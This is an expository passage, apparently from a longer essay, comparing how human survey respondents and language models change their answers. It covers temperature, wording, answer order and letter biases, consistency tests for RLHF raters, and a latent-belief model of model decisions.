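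Graham interprets these people's answers as "miseducated" guesses. Someone who does not remember how lasers work may reason his way to an answer from something he half knows and feel sure of it. A few weeks later he may reason differently. Graham thinks answers given with middling or low certainty are close to blind guesses.

Random choice from a fixed belief cannot explain why people change answers they were certain of. When *p* is 1, the chance of a change, 2*p*(1 − *p*), is zero, so a person who was completely certain both times should never change his answer, even if he matches probabilities. If he does, either his certainty did not last or he overstated it. Certainty at the moment of answering is therefore a poor sign of a lasting belief. He may still have believed his answer when he gave it, because a person can form a belief on the spot and then lose it.

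Slips can make false beliefs look less stable than correct ones, just as they can for people who seem to disagree with their own party. Suppose 90% of people firmly know a fact, 10% firmly believe the opposite, and everyone clicks the option they didn't intend 3% of the time. About 97% of those who gave the correct answer will give it again, but only about 77% of those who gave the false one will, because more than a fifth of the false answers were slips by people who knew the fact. This gap shrinks as the false belief becomes more common.

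Some false answers do seem to express real beliefs. In *Trump's Big Lie*, Graham considers whether people who endorse the false claim in polls that the 2020 presidential election was stolen from Donald Trump are guessing or only showing support for their party. He concludes that they believe it. He regards this as a rare exception, since polls on most issues exaggerate how many Americans believe misinformation.

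## How to compare a person's instability with a model's

Suppose a researcher asks a language model a set of questions twice and 10% of its answers change. Jenke and King's figure for people is 23%, but the model isn't necessarily more consistent than people are. The two percentages average over different things, and the researcher chose some of the conditions that produced the model's figure.

Jenke and King used Claude to simulate 1,500 respondents who resembled their human ones in age, race, education, party and other traits, and gave them the same survey. The simulated respondents changed their answers far less often than the human ones did. This result served Jenke and King's purpose of checking that bots had not contaminated their human sample. It is much weaker evidence about the stability of Claude's own views, partly because Claude was answering as 1,500 different characters.

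### One respondent or many

A human disagreement rate pools many people, each of whom answers only twice. The 23% could therefore mean that everyone is moderately unstable, or that 46% of people pick either answer with equal probability each time and the rest never change theirs.

A model can answer the same question hundreds of times, each time in a new conversation. If it answers "yes" in 320 of 400 runs, its probability of "yes" is about 0.80, with a margin of error of about 4 points, and two answers picked at random will differ about 32% of the time. No survey could get such an estimate from a person, because the person would soon remember the question.

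The ambiguity returns if the researcher averages over questions. A model with an average rate of 23% on 100 questions may be moderately unstable on all of them, or perfectly stable on 54 and evenly split on 46. With a model, however, the researcher can find out which is true by checking each question separately.

It also matters whether the model as a whole or each conversation counts as the respondent. Write *m* for the average probability of "yes" across a public, and *V* for the variance of that probability from person to person. Then

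- two answers from the same person differ at an average rate of 2*m*(1 − *m*) − 2*V*
- two answers from two people picked at random differ at a rate of 2*m*(1 − *m*)

In an evenly divided public, two people picked at random disagree half the time, even if both are perfectly stable. A model's rate of 32% should be compared with that 50% if each conversation is like a separate person, and with the 23% if the model is a single respondent. The second comparison is the relevant one for asking what the model itself believes, because the first assumes that each conversation has its own beliefs.

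### What the temperature contributes

Take a model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 at temperature 1, and vary only the temperature.

| Temperature | Probability of "yes" | Two runs differ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 94% | 11% |
| 0.74 | 87% | 23% |
| 1 | 80% | 32% |
| 2 | 67% | 44% |

At a temperature of 0.74 this model matches the human average exactly, and at 0.5 it looks twice as stable as people. The model is the same in every row, so a near-zero rate at temperature 0 is not evidence either way about whether it believes its answer.

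In practice the rate at temperature 0 is not quite zero, because running a model is not perfectly deterministic. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reports that in 0.2 to 4.9% of cases, repeated runs differed in whether the answer was correct, even though the program always took the most likely token.

Temperature 1 is the least arbitrary choice because it leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. When the answer is one word, a researcher can also read those probabilities directly, as Kang did. But if the model writes out its reasoning first, the probability of the final "yes" depends on the reasoning in that run, so the researcher has to repeat the whole run many times. Some models put nearly all their probability on one option, so their answers will hardly ever change at any ordinary temperature.

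### Memory, change and missing answers

For people, Jenke and King set three conditions: nothing relevant changes between the two questions, respondents don't remember the first one, and dropping out is unrelated to stability. Under these conditions, the instability rate should not exceed 50%, the rate expected from coin-tossing.

A fresh context meets the memory condition exactly, but a long conversation breaks it because the model may repeat its first answer. The model may also become more likely to give a different answer, since people often repeat a question when they are unhappy with the reply. Its two answers could then disagree 100% of the time, which is possible only when they are not independent. If each of Jenke and King's simulated respondents took the whole survey in one conversation, some of their stability may have come from copying earlier answers.

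When a model is asked the same question twice, the difference most likely to matter is a change in the model itself, since a company may update the system behind a product without renaming it. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a procedure for checking which brands models recommend, treats drift across versions and over time as a separate source of variance and notes that it can look like noise. If a researcher runs half the repeats in March and half in May, two stable but different versions could look like one unstable model. The researcher can largely avoid this by running the repeats close together, on a recorded version.

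A model can refuse to answer a survey question, though it can't drop out of the survey as a person can. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) describes a test that asked each model the same question ten times with different random seeds (the numbers that start off the random choices). If fewer than two of the ten replies were valid, the researchers recorded the model's instability as undefined. Recording it as zero would have made a model that refused every time look perfectly stable. A fair comparison also has to treat a model's refusals the same way as a person's "don't know", either counting both as answers or leaving both out.

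### Separating rewording from repetition

Many experiments on models change the wording or the order of the options, whereas the 23% figure for people comes from identical questions. To compare the two, we need to know how much of a model's disagreement between two wordings would have occurred even if the wording had stayed the same.

Suppose a respondent says "yes" to one wording with probability *p*₁ and to the other with probability *p*₂, and that the answers are independent. The answers to the two wordings differ with probability

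*p*₁(1 − *p*₂) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₁)

If the respondent instead heard the same wording twice, the rate would be 2*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) for one wording and 2*p*₂(1 − *p*₂) for the other. The average of those two repeat rates is

*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)

Subtracting this average from the first expression leaves *p*₁² + *p*₂² − 2*p*₁*p*₂, which is (*p*₁ − *p*₂)². So the disagreement between two wordings equals the average of their repeat rates plus the square of the wording effect.

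If the probability of a given answer is 0.8 under one wording and 0.6 under the other, the answers to the two wordings differ 44% of the time. When the same wording is repeated, the answers differ 32% of the time for the first wording and 48% for the second, an average of 40%. The change in wording shifts the probability by a substantial 20 points but adds only 4 points of disagreement. A researcher who reported the 44% as framing sensitivity would mostly be reporting response instability.

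Setting the temperature to 0 removes the repeat rates but can hide or exaggerate the effect of wording. If the probability of "yes" is 0.8 for one wording and 0.6 for the other, the model answers "yes" to both, which hides the 20-point effect. If the probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49, it answers "yes" to one and "no" to the other every time, although the effect is only 2 points. At temperature 0, rewording a two-option question shows only whether the most likely answer changed. The changes that Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell found when they reversed the options at temperature 0 could therefore reflect large or small shifts in probability.

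*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* includes the comparison the formula requires, between repeated and reworded questions at the same temperature (0.7). On TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions that invite common misconceptions, two answers from the small model Qwen-3 8B differed in correctness 6.6% of the time when the wording was the same and 17.2% of the time when it was different. The 10.6-point difference is roughly the average squared wording effect. If every pair of wordings had the same effect, that effect would be about 33 points (the square root of 0.106). The 10.6-point difference would also arise if about one pair in ten completely reversed the result and the others had no effect.

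Rewording a question produced more disagreement than repeating it in 11 of the study's 12 settings. In the exception, the model got only about 1% of the questions right, which left little room for correctness to vary. The study counts two different wrong answers as agreement, so its disagreement rates probably understate how often the answers changed.

Researchers who run each prompt only once can easily mistake sampling noise for a wording effect. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 10 to 34% of the variance in output to differences between runs of the same model, and therefore warns against drawing only one sample per prompt. *Brittlebench* (2026), a study of how rewording affects models' scores, treats its main estimate of sensitivity to prompts as an upper bound because its analysis does not separate out variation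 between runs. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) advises researchers who label texts with models to check reliability separately across repeated samples, prompts and models.

Survey researchers could use the same formula. Suppose a new wording moves the public's total by 20 points. If it shifts everyone's probability by 20 points, it adds 4 points to the disagreement rate. If it completely reverses the answers of one person in five and leaves the rest unchanged, it adds 20. Researchers cannot distinguish these cases with a split ballot, but they could by giving some people the same wording twice and others both wordings, provided that people did not remember their first answer.

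### Tests designed for human raters

Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers should check whether these ratings express preferences at all before combining them. They use the survey literature to build tests that sort ratings into four categories.

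| Category | What lies behind the rating | Test or sign |
|---|---|---|
| Nonattitude | No preference; the rater answers because the task requires it | Very different scores for the identical item, with no plausible reason to care about it |
| Constructed preference | A judgement formed on the spot from whatever stands out | Different scores for equivalent wordings |
| Measurement artefact | Confusion, inattention or misuse of the scale | Illogical scores, or scores that change with the order of presentation |
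| Genuine preference | A real attitude, though perhaps a weakly formed one | Similar scores over time and across wordings, which fit related ratings and predict choices |

The paper's formal version of the tests assumes that a rater who has a preference will almost always give the same answer when only superficial features change. This is close to Converse's model, in which one group gives fixed answers and the other answers at random, and it would misclassify someone who leans one way but has reasons on both sides. Elsewhere the paper allows for such people, accepting that someone who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference worth training on, although that person's answers in two randomly chosen contexts would differ 37.5% of the time.

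To apply the repetition test, they searched PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot replies. They found 44 cases in which a person's scores for the same reply to the same prompt differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. They classified 25 as nonattitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artefacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. One rater gave the same friendly reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another was shown a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, and scored it 87 and 54. That answer could seem either balanced or evasive.

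These counts do not show how common nonattitudes are, because the researchers looked only at inconsistent cases. They also relied on their own judgement of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. They classified all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as nonattitudes, and they take this pattern as support for the categories. But the pattern follows largely from how they classified the cases.

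In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate how harmful each of 150 requests to an AI system was, from 0 to 100. For the rewording test, Ghafouri and colleagues picked out three pairs of these requests that they considered equivalent. In 16.7% of cases, a person's two scores for a pair were more than 30 points apart.

Nobody rated the same request twice, so there is no repeat rate to subtract from the 16.7%. For two requests about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, the average scores were 80 and 65, which suggests that the wording affected the scores or that the requests were not really equivalent. For two requests about finding weaknesses in software, the averages were 48 and 49, yet 22% of people gave scores more than 30 points apart. The wording may have raised some people's scores and lowered others', but ordinary response instability could produce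 the same result.

The paper claims that removing the more inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on whether a request is harmful for 18.6% of requests, but its appendix gives a lower figure. In simulated panels of five raters, the verdict changed for 17 of the 150 requests (11.3%) when the panels were drawn only from the more consistent half of the raters, and for 11 when they were drawn only from the less consistent half. The 18.6% figure seems to add the two, which total 28 requests, or 18.7%. Some of the flips may be due to chance, since removing a random half of the raters would also change some close verdicts.

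The researchers judged each rater's consistency by comparing how much the scores varied among requests on the same theme with the variation among random sets of that rater's scores. But Li and colleagues had deliberately chosen requests that ranged from harmless to clearly harmful. A careful rater who scores mild and serious requests about crime differently could therefore count as inconsistent, while one who gives every request about crime a 90 would count as consistent. This might help explain why the "consistent" raters gave scores 13 points higher on average. The flips show that the choice of raters affects the verdict, but they don't show that unstable answers are the reason.

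### Which tests work on models

The repetition test needs the most change when it is used on a model. For people, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend leaving at least 20 other items before repeating one, and repeating 15 to 20 items to judge a single rater. With a model, the researcher can ask each repeat in a fresh context instead, and can repeat one item until the probability of each answer is clear. But every model passes at temperature 0, apart from small computational differences, and at higher temperatures the amount of inconsistency depends on the temperature chosen. The probability of each answer at a stated temperature is therefore a more useful result than a pass or a fail.

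The rewording test works almost the same way for models as for people, as long as the researcher also repeats each wording. Writing equivalent questions is still difficult. Ghafouri and colleagues rightly reject the pair "Is this response accurate?" and "Is this response accurate and complete?", because the second question adds a requirement. But they accept a pair that asks how "harmful" and how "dangerous" a prompt is. An insult can be harmful without being dangerous, so a model could answer those two questions differently without making a mistake.

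Changing the order of the options reveals errors in both people's and models' answers, but the usual explanation for people does not apply to models. Ghafouri and colleagues associate order effects with satisficing, which means settling for an acceptable answer to save effort. A model has the whole list in its context every time, so a position effect does not show that it stopped reading early. Ghafouri and colleagues also note that models used as judges have position biases.

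Checking whether answers to related questions fit together also has to work differently for models. With people, a researcher can see which answers tend to go together across many respondents. A single model is only one respondent, so the researcher has to compare its answers across many questions. For both people and models, consistent answers do not guarantee that the respondent understood the question as intended. For example, someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" could give the same answer every time the question is repeated.

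Diagnosing a nonattitude is the hardest part to transfer from people to models. Ghafouri and colleagues could classify the scores of 10, 50 and 100 for a greeting as a nonattitude because they knew roughly what people care about and could think of no preference that would explain the scores. Whether a model has preferences or beliefs about a subject is disputed. The same three scores from a model would show that its ratings were unstable, but we would have much less reason to conclude that it had no underlying preference.

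## Experiments that put survey questions to language models

Two large experiments from 2023 set the pattern for much of the later work. In one, Tjuatja and colleagues gave nine models from OpenAI and Meta's Llama 2 series 2,578 pairs of questions, each made up of a survey question and an altered version of it. Some alterations reproduced five effects known from human surveys, such as the difference in answers when a question uses "forbid" instead of "allow". Others introduced three kinds of typing error, which do not affect people's answers. All nine models departed from the human pattern, for example by shifting their answers in the opposite direction to people or by changing them in response to a typo.

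Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, asked 43 models 25 questions from the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau uses to collect information such as people's sex, education and income. They gave the models no persona and read the probabilities of the answer letters. In one test they shuffled the answers but kept the letters in alphabetical order, so a model that chose by content should have picked each letter equally often. All the models had a substantial bias towards A, and the smaller ones tended to give one letter almost every time. The bias remained when the researchers moved the letter A to other places in the list, so it was at least partly a bias towards the letter itself.

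To cancel the bias, they averaged each model's probabilities over the possible orders of the answers. For base models, which have not had the further training that makes a chatbot, the result was close to an even split on every question, including whether the respondent had given birth in the past year, to which most people say no. But a model can strongly favor one answer in each order and still average to an even split. If it gives a probability of 90% to whichever answer has the letter A, its probability for "male" is 90% in one order and 10% in the other, which averages to 50%.

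This undermined earlier studies on which social groups a model's opinions resemble. If a model's averaged answers are evenly split, it will look most like the group whose answers are most evenly split, whatever that group thinks. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern in both the census questions and the surveys used in the earlier studies.

The census questions are a poor test of belief. A model answering as itself has no sex, income or health insurance to report, so its answers are more like people's opinions on the fictitious Public Affairs Act than their opinions on government spending. Both experiments also used models that have long been superseded. The strongest in either was GPT-4, and many were far weaker.

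### Where models move as people do

Rupprecht and colleagues tested a wider range of changes on newer models. They asked nine models 62 questions from the World Values Survey, without giving them a persona. Each model answered every version of every question 25 times at a fixed temperature, giving 167,400 answers in total. The strongest models were Gemini-1.5-Pro and Llama-3.3-70B, both from 2024. The other seven were small, with at most 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

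All nine models chose the first answer in a list, such as "very important", more often when the list was reversed and that answer came last. The increase was more than twentyfold for Llama-3.1-8B and ranged from 5% to 189% for the other eight. According to Kang, a 2026 version of the study with 18 models found the same tendency in almost all of them.

Answer order can change people's responses by similar amounts. In the 1982 experiment on oil supplies, putting the "run out" answer last increased the share of very certain people who chose it by about 110%. The change was smaller than that for six of the nine models. The comparison is rough, because the oil figure comes from a single question with a known effect, while the models' figures pool 62 questions. Still, it gives no reason to think most of these models were more affected by answer order than people were.

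The cause is probably different, because a model has the whole written list in its context. It is unclear how much of the effect came from position alone. In the example that Rupprecht and colleagues print, each answer keeps its number when the list is reversed, which would rule out a bias towards a particular digit. But in their description of the method, reversing the list changes which number goes with which answer.

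Offering a middle option moved the larger models towards the centre of the scale, as it does with people. With eleven options, every model except the smallest chose the middle one more often than any other. People probably shift because they hold moderate views, but a model might shift because companies often train chatbots not to take sides on contested subjects.

Rupprecht and colleagues also removed the "don't know" option, expecting the models' answers to move towards the centre. Only some of the smaller models' answers did, and only weakly. The researchers count this shift as a human bias that the models did not consistently reproduce. However, Schuman and Presser often found that offering people a "don't know" option hardly changed the balance of opinion among those who still answered, so it isn't clear that the larger models differ from people here.

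Rupprecht and colleagues suggest that a model's apparent attitudes may be artefacts of the prompt, citing work by Paul Röttger and colleagues, who found that models often contradicted their multiple-choice answers when they could reply in their own words. But the people Jennifer Hochschild interviewed about equality also qualified their answers and contradicted themselves when she let them talk. If such contradictions are a reason to doubt a model's multiple-choice answers, they are a reason to doubt people's as well.

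Models can also predict how people will react to a question. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of models as substitutes for survey respondents, cites research in which language model simulations predicted the effects of survey experiments about as well as human forecasters did. Predicting people's reactions is a different ability from reacting as they do. A political scientist can predict that more people will refuse to "allow" a speech than will "forbid" it, without being swayed by the wording herself. A model may likewise have learned from its training text how people respond, without responding that way itself.

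In the 1997 Gallup poll, more people called Bill Clinton honest when the question about him came after the one about Al Gore, and fewer called Gore honest when his question came second. Kang's audit found the opposite effect in Qwen3-4B. When the model answered for itself, its probability of calling Clinton honest was 28 points lower if his question came second, and its probability of calling Gore honest was 46 points higher if his did. These figures average over the two ways of assigning the letters A and B, and neither assignment produced the human pattern.

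### Where models move and people do not

The letters assigned to the answers made a large difference in Kang's experiment. One pair of questions asked whether only a few or many white people dislike black people, and whether only a few or many black people dislike white people. When A stood for "a few", reversing the order of the questions changed the model's two probabilities by a total of less than 1 point. When A stood for "many", the total was 82 points. The letter beside an answer is unlikely to affect a person this much.

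Kang also tested a regularity that Wang and colleagues had found in human surveys, where people's answers to two questions differ from each other about equally often whichever question comes first. The model passed on a pair of questions if the rates for the two orders were within 2 points of each other. It failed on 13 of 18 pairs, and on 11 of those the gap was at least 18 points. Thirteen of the 18 pairs used letters, and swapping the letters changed whether the model passed on four of these.

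The Clinton and Gore questions show why an average over both assignments can mislead. Under one assignment, the model's two answers differed 56 percentage points more often when Gore came first. Under the other, they differed 92 points more often when Clinton came first. Averaging the two results gives a gap of 18 points, with more differences when Clinton came first, which doesn't describe the model's behaviour under either assignment.

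Xinpeng Wang and colleagues showed in 2024 that the probabilities of a model's first token can disagree with the answer it goes on to write. This is less of a concern for Kang's experiment, which measured probabilities instead of written answers, because the model had to answer with a single letter or word and almost none of the probability went to anything else. Kang also sampled 200 pairs of answers in each order for a few chosen items, and the results agreed with the probabilities.

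Typing errors and paraphrases also affected the models that Rupprecht and colleagues tested, but their main measure makes the size of the effect hard to judge. They counted a model as fully robust on a question only if its 25 answers to the altered version had exactly the same distribution as its 25 answers to the original. Llama-3.3-70B and Gemini-1.5-Pro were often fully robust on more than half the questions, while Llama-3.2-1B was fully robust on fewer than 5% on average.

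A model can fail this test even if the alteration has no effect. The table shows how often two sets of 25 answers to the same two-option question would match exactly, assuming the answers are independent.

| Probability of the likelier answer | Two sets of 25 answers match exactly |
|---|---|
| 50% | 11% |
| 90% | 19% |
| 99% | 64% |
| 99.9% | 95% |

A model that gives one answer 90% of the time would fail about four times in five even if nothing about the question had changed. The measure therefore mixes sensitivity to framing with random variation in answers. Smaller models did answer more randomly when asked the identical question repeatedly, which may explain much of their low pass rate. Randomness may also partly explain why models passed less often on questions with ten options than on questions with four, since more options leave more room for chance differences.

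Comparing different changes within the same model is safer, because chance affects each comparison about equally. One of the mildest changes was a plea not to refuse that included "This is very important to my research!" For three of the models, the table gives the share of questions on which each passed.

| Model | Plea added | Answers in reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82% | 50% |
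| Llama-3.1-8B | 35% | 8% |
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | 74% | 69% |

The order of the answers clearly affected both Llama models. Reversing the list affected Gemini only slightly more than adding the plea did. The strongest models can therefore differ greatly in how much the order affects them.

The same kind of comparison suggests that paraphrasing a question generally changed the models' answers more than replacing a few words with synonyms. Replacing letters with wrong ones changed answers more than swapping two letters in a word. Rupprecht and colleagues suggest that models may have seen many swapped letters in training, because people often make this mistake when typing. Paraphrasing the question and reversing the order of the answer options together had the largest effect on every model but one.

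*The Generation Gap* (2024), a study of age bias in models' values, put each of 249 questions from the World Values Survey into eight different prompts. On 56.3% of the questions, the eight prompts did not all produce the same answer. On about 20%, no answer came up more than three times. If each prompt produced one answer, these and the study's other percentages imply that two prompts picked at random would produce different answers at least 27% of the time.

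Many of those differences were probably small. On 95.5% of the questions, more than half the answers fell on the same option or one next to it. People also make small moves on long scales, as they did on the seven-point scale of government services.

*The Generation Gap* handles the variation by averaging the eight answers. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* objects that using more prompts does not address whether the model answers from any inner "belief".

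*Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) compares belief-style questions with objective ones and finds that the effect of changing a prompt depends on the type of question, the kind of change and the model, so results on values may not carry over to questions of fact.

### Where people vary and models stay fixed

Kang's model hardly ever changed its answer when the prompt stayed the same, because it put nearly all its probability on one answer, a condition called saturation. Kang called a pair of questions saturated if one answer had a probability above 99% at more than half the points Kang measured, and 17 of the 18 pairs were saturated. At a saturated point, two runs at temperature 1 would give different answers less than 2% of the time, compared with 23% for the people in Jenke and King's surveys.

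The same model can look far more or far less stable than people, depending on the test. Suppose it answers "yes" 99% of the time when "yes" is option A and 1% of the time when "yes" is option B. Repeating the question with the same letters changes the answer about 2% of the time, while swapping the letters changes it about 98% of the time. People also change their answers when the wording changes, but rarely this consistently.

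The changes that Khan and colleagues found in five large models at temperature 0 could reflect large or small shifts in probability. If those models were as saturated as Kang's, large shifts from nearly 100% to nearly 0% are more likely. We can't tell from Kang's results whether Khan's models were that saturated, because Kang tested only one small model and warns against generalising from it.

Asking the model to answer as an average American did not restore the variation. Kang repeated eight of the pairs with this persona, and seven remained saturated. If 57% of Americans trusted Clinton, a model asked for the average American's answer could reasonably say "yes" every time. To reproduce the 43% who did not trust him, a researcher would need to ask the model to play many different Americans, or ask it for the percentage.

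The persona did change which answers the model gave. For one pair of questions from a 1979 survey, order had almost no effect when the model answered without a persona. With the persona, the two answers almost always agreed in one order and almost always differed in the other. A persona can therefore make a model more sensitive to question order without making its answers more varied.

Jenke and King had Claude, a much more capable model than Qwen3-4B, simulate 1,500 different Americans. The simulated respondents changed their answers far less often than real people did.

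The simulated respondents could have disagreed with one another, since even a closely divided public can consist of people who never change sides. A simulation can therefore reproduce the differences between respondents but miss the changes in each person's answers.

A simulated sample can also get the differences between respondents wrong. *Probable but Not Valid* cites studies in which samples simulated by models matched human averages but varied too little, and others in which models made members of the same social group too similar. Such a sample would have too few people who disagree with their own group, as well as too few who contradict themselves.

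The simulated respondents' stable answers do not show that they had firmer opinions than people. They could not hurry or be distracted as people can, and a low sampling temperature would make their answers stable even if their leanings were weak.

A model can also be consistent because it refuses to answer. When Rupprecht and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B about elections, it failed to give a usable answer in 91.3% of cases, even to the original questions. They suspect that the model is restricted in what it may say about some topics. Its high consistency therefore reveals little about what it would otherwise have answered.

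It is not known why Kang's model was so saturated. One possible cause Kang lists is training on people's preferences, which can make a model's output less varied. The model may also have favored certain letters regardless of the answers they stood for. Or it may have leaned strongly toward certain answers on some questions. If so, its answers should stay the same when the letters are swapped and when it can reply in other formats. On affirmative action for women and for racial minorities, for example, neither the order of the questions nor the letters made much difference. The existing experiment cannot distinguish these causes, so Kang proposes varying the stage of training and the answer format separately.

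Results are hard to compare across studies because many settings can affect them. In *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice*, Crainic, Yee and Koh list model, persona, framing, tone, temperature and number of worked examples, and say that researchers who simulate survey respondents do not disclose these choices. Their own analysis has 2,592 cells, even though it covers six models and only three questions from the 2024 American National Election Studies.

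The model's strength may matter most. The clearest evidence that letters can reverse an answer comes from Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, and the strongest models that Rupprecht and colleagues tested date from 2024. The larger models in that study were generally steadier, but the order of the answers still affected them. These results don't establish how many of Qwen3-4B's weaknesses remain in the strongest models of 2026.

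## Testing whether one underlying belief explains a model's answers

Two conflicting answers can come from a single belief. Suppose a model is 60% sure that a patient has kidney disease. When asked to recommend screening if the probability is at least one in three, it recommends screening. It is then offered a bet that gains 2 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point if not. Accepting would gain 0.8 points on average at 60%, but the model declines because it accepts bets only when it is at least 70% sure. It acted as if the disease were likely in the first case and as if it were not in the second, even though its estimate was 60% in both.

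Smolin and Wilder test whether real models' answers fit this kind of explanation. They treat a model's degree of belief as a latent (unobserved) variable, infer it from several of the model's answers, and use it to predict other answers they held back.

With only one patient, the explanation is too easy, because some pair of thresholds will fit any pair of answers. It becomes testable when the same thresholds have to work for hundreds of patients. For each yes-or-no request, Smolin and Wilder assume that

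logit Pr(yes) = α + β × logit(*z*)

where *z* is the degree of belief and logit(*z*) is the logarithm of the odds, ln(*z*/(1 − *z*)). Each request has its own α and β, which stay the same for every patient. A larger β means that the answer follows the belief more closely. The threshold, at which yes and no are equally likely, is the belief whose logit is −α/β. The table applies the equation to the two requests above, with β set to 3 for both.

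| Degree of belief | Yes to screening (threshold 33%) | Yes to the bet (threshold 70%) | The two answers differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | under 1% | 11% |
| 60% | 96% | 21% | 77% |
| 90% | over 99% | 98% | 2% |

When the model's belief is 60%, its two answers conflict about three times in four, nearly always in the same direction. The conflicts are concentrated among patients the model is unsure about. If the two answers did not share an underlying belief, knowing one would not help predict the other.

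### Sixteen requests about each case

Smolin and Wilder gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains. The first was kidney disease, where the cases were profiles of people from an American health survey. In the second, the models read transcripts of games in progress of Werewolf, in which most players try to work out who is secretly a werewolf. In the third, the models read about two conditions in a social-science experiment and judged which produced the higher average response.

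Each model answered 16 requests about every case. Three were about how likely something was, such as the patient having the disease. The model answered one with a number, one with a choice from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and one with a range of probabilities. Another request was for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The remaining 12 combined three framings with four thresholds (5%, 10%, 20% and 33.3%). The first framing stated the threshold, the second stated how much worse it was to miss a case than to raise a false alarm, and the third offered a bet. At the 10% threshold, for instance, a miss was nine times as bad as a false alarm, and the bet gained 9 points or lost 1. At any given threshold, anyone who cares only about the average result should make the same decision under all three framings.

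The models answered at temperature 1 and wrote out their reasoning before each answer. Smolin and Wilder estimated α and β for each request from most of the cases and kept a fifth for testing. To give *z* a scale, they assumed that the probability a model reports equals, on average, its degree of belief. For each test case, they inferred *z* from the three answers about likelihood and predicted the 13 decisions, then did the reverse.

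For the most capable models, the predictions ordered 80 to 95% of pairs of cases correctly, compared with 50% for guessing, and accounted for roughly 60 to 90% of the variance in the answers. The predictions were much less accurate for weak models, whose answers tended to follow the inferred belief, but only loosely. The test may overstate how well some of these models did, because Smolin and Wilder kept only cases in which all 16 answers were usable. For Llama 3.1 70B, that left 63% of the Werewolf cases.

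Inferring one number for each case was enough, since inferring two, or allowing a more flexible curve than the equation above, hardly changed the accuracy. For the best models, the reported probability alone gave over 90% of the predictive performance that Smolin and Wilder got by using all the other answers.

### Framings and domains left out of the fit

Smolin and Wilder estimated a separate threshold for each kind of request, so an observer would so far need to have seen a model answer that kind of request before. Separate thresholds also let the method fit many odd responses. If a model treated "10%" as 40%, its estimated threshold would be 40%.

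A stricter version uses the threshold stated or implied in the request, written τ, and the same α and β for all three framings:

logit Pr(yes) = α + β × (logit(*z*) − logit(τ))

Smolin and Wilder fitted this equation to two framings and predicted decisions in the third. They did the same with the three domains, and then left out a framing and a domain together. For the strongest models, the predictions still separated yes from no almost perfectly and accounted for about 60 to 80% of the variance. The predictions were less accurate in one combination, when the researchers inferred the belief from the answers about likelihood and predicted Werewolf decisions from the other two domains. Accuracy fell much more for weaker models than for strong ones when the observer had no examples from the same setting.

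The fitted thresholds may explain this. For GPT-5.6 Terra, a strong OpenAI model, they were close to the instructed thresholds and differed little between framings. For Qwen3 32B and Gemma 3 4B, which are weaker, they were further off and depended on the framing. Models often needed more confidence in something to bet on it than to act on it in another framing. This could be a mistake or ordinary caution about risk, and Smolin and Wilder do not say which.

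Smolin and Wilder conclude that even the weaker models can usefully be described as having degrees of belief, though not necessarily in the form of probabilities. On this view, a framing effect shows that a model applies different thresholds to equivalent requests. This is a fault in following instructions, but the same belief can still lie behind the answers. Whenever the conflicting answers still vary together from case to case, this explanation is better than saying the model has no belief.

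### The same move as Achen's

Achen also treated what Americans' changing answers had in common as a stable attitude and the rest as independent error. But with only three survey waves, his model fitted almost any data. Smolin and Wilder's model makes predictions about answers, framings and domains that were not used to fit it, and these predictions failed for some language models. Their model also gives a number for each case, whereas Achen's correction only estimates how reliable answers are across a whole public.

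A wide spread of patients raises Smolin and Wilder's scores, just as a wide spread of opinions raises the correlations in a panel. Almost any sensible rule will rank an elderly diabetic above a healthy 25-year-old on every request, so a set with many such contrasts would make a model look very coherent. The same model would probably score lower on a set made up entirely of borderline patients.

### What besides a belief could produce these results

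All the cases concern uncertain facts, and a model could have a steady estimate of a patient's risk without a steady view on government spending. The results therefore do not contradict the instability other researchers found in answers to survey questions about values and policies.

Smolin and Wilder also did not test the change that affected Kang's model most. Option A counts as yes in all 13 decisions. A constant preference for the letter A would make the model say yes at lower degrees of belief, which would lower the fitted thresholds, but the predictions could remain just as accurate. Detecting this preference would require swapping the letters.

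A model can also rank its degrees of belief correctly when the numbers are wrong. Suppose it reports risks of 2%, 4% and 8% for three patients whose real risks are 10%, 20% and 40%. The ranking is correct, and if the model's decisions follow the same figures, they will be easy to predict. But if it is told to screen anyone with a risk of at least 10%, it will screen none of them. Smolin and Wilder's main scores measure how well an observer can predict the model, so a model that is consistently wrong can score as highly as one that is right.

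A more basic worry is that something in the description of the case could drive all 16 answers without the model holding a belief. A simple risk calculator could add up points for age, diabetes and blood pressure, convert the total into a probability, and compare it with the threshold each request implies. That single number would predict the calculator's answers almost perfectly, but few people would say that the calculator believes the patient is ill. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs. The experiment cannot settle the philosophical question of whether successful prediction is enough for belief.

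They did check whether the inferred belief contained all the evidence a model used in its decisions, as a belief should. If a model used a symptom when deciding but not when estimating the probability, its decisions would contain information about the patient that the inferred belief lacked. For capable models, the estimated amount of such information was small, but the calculator would pass this check too.

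### Beliefs that move during reasoning

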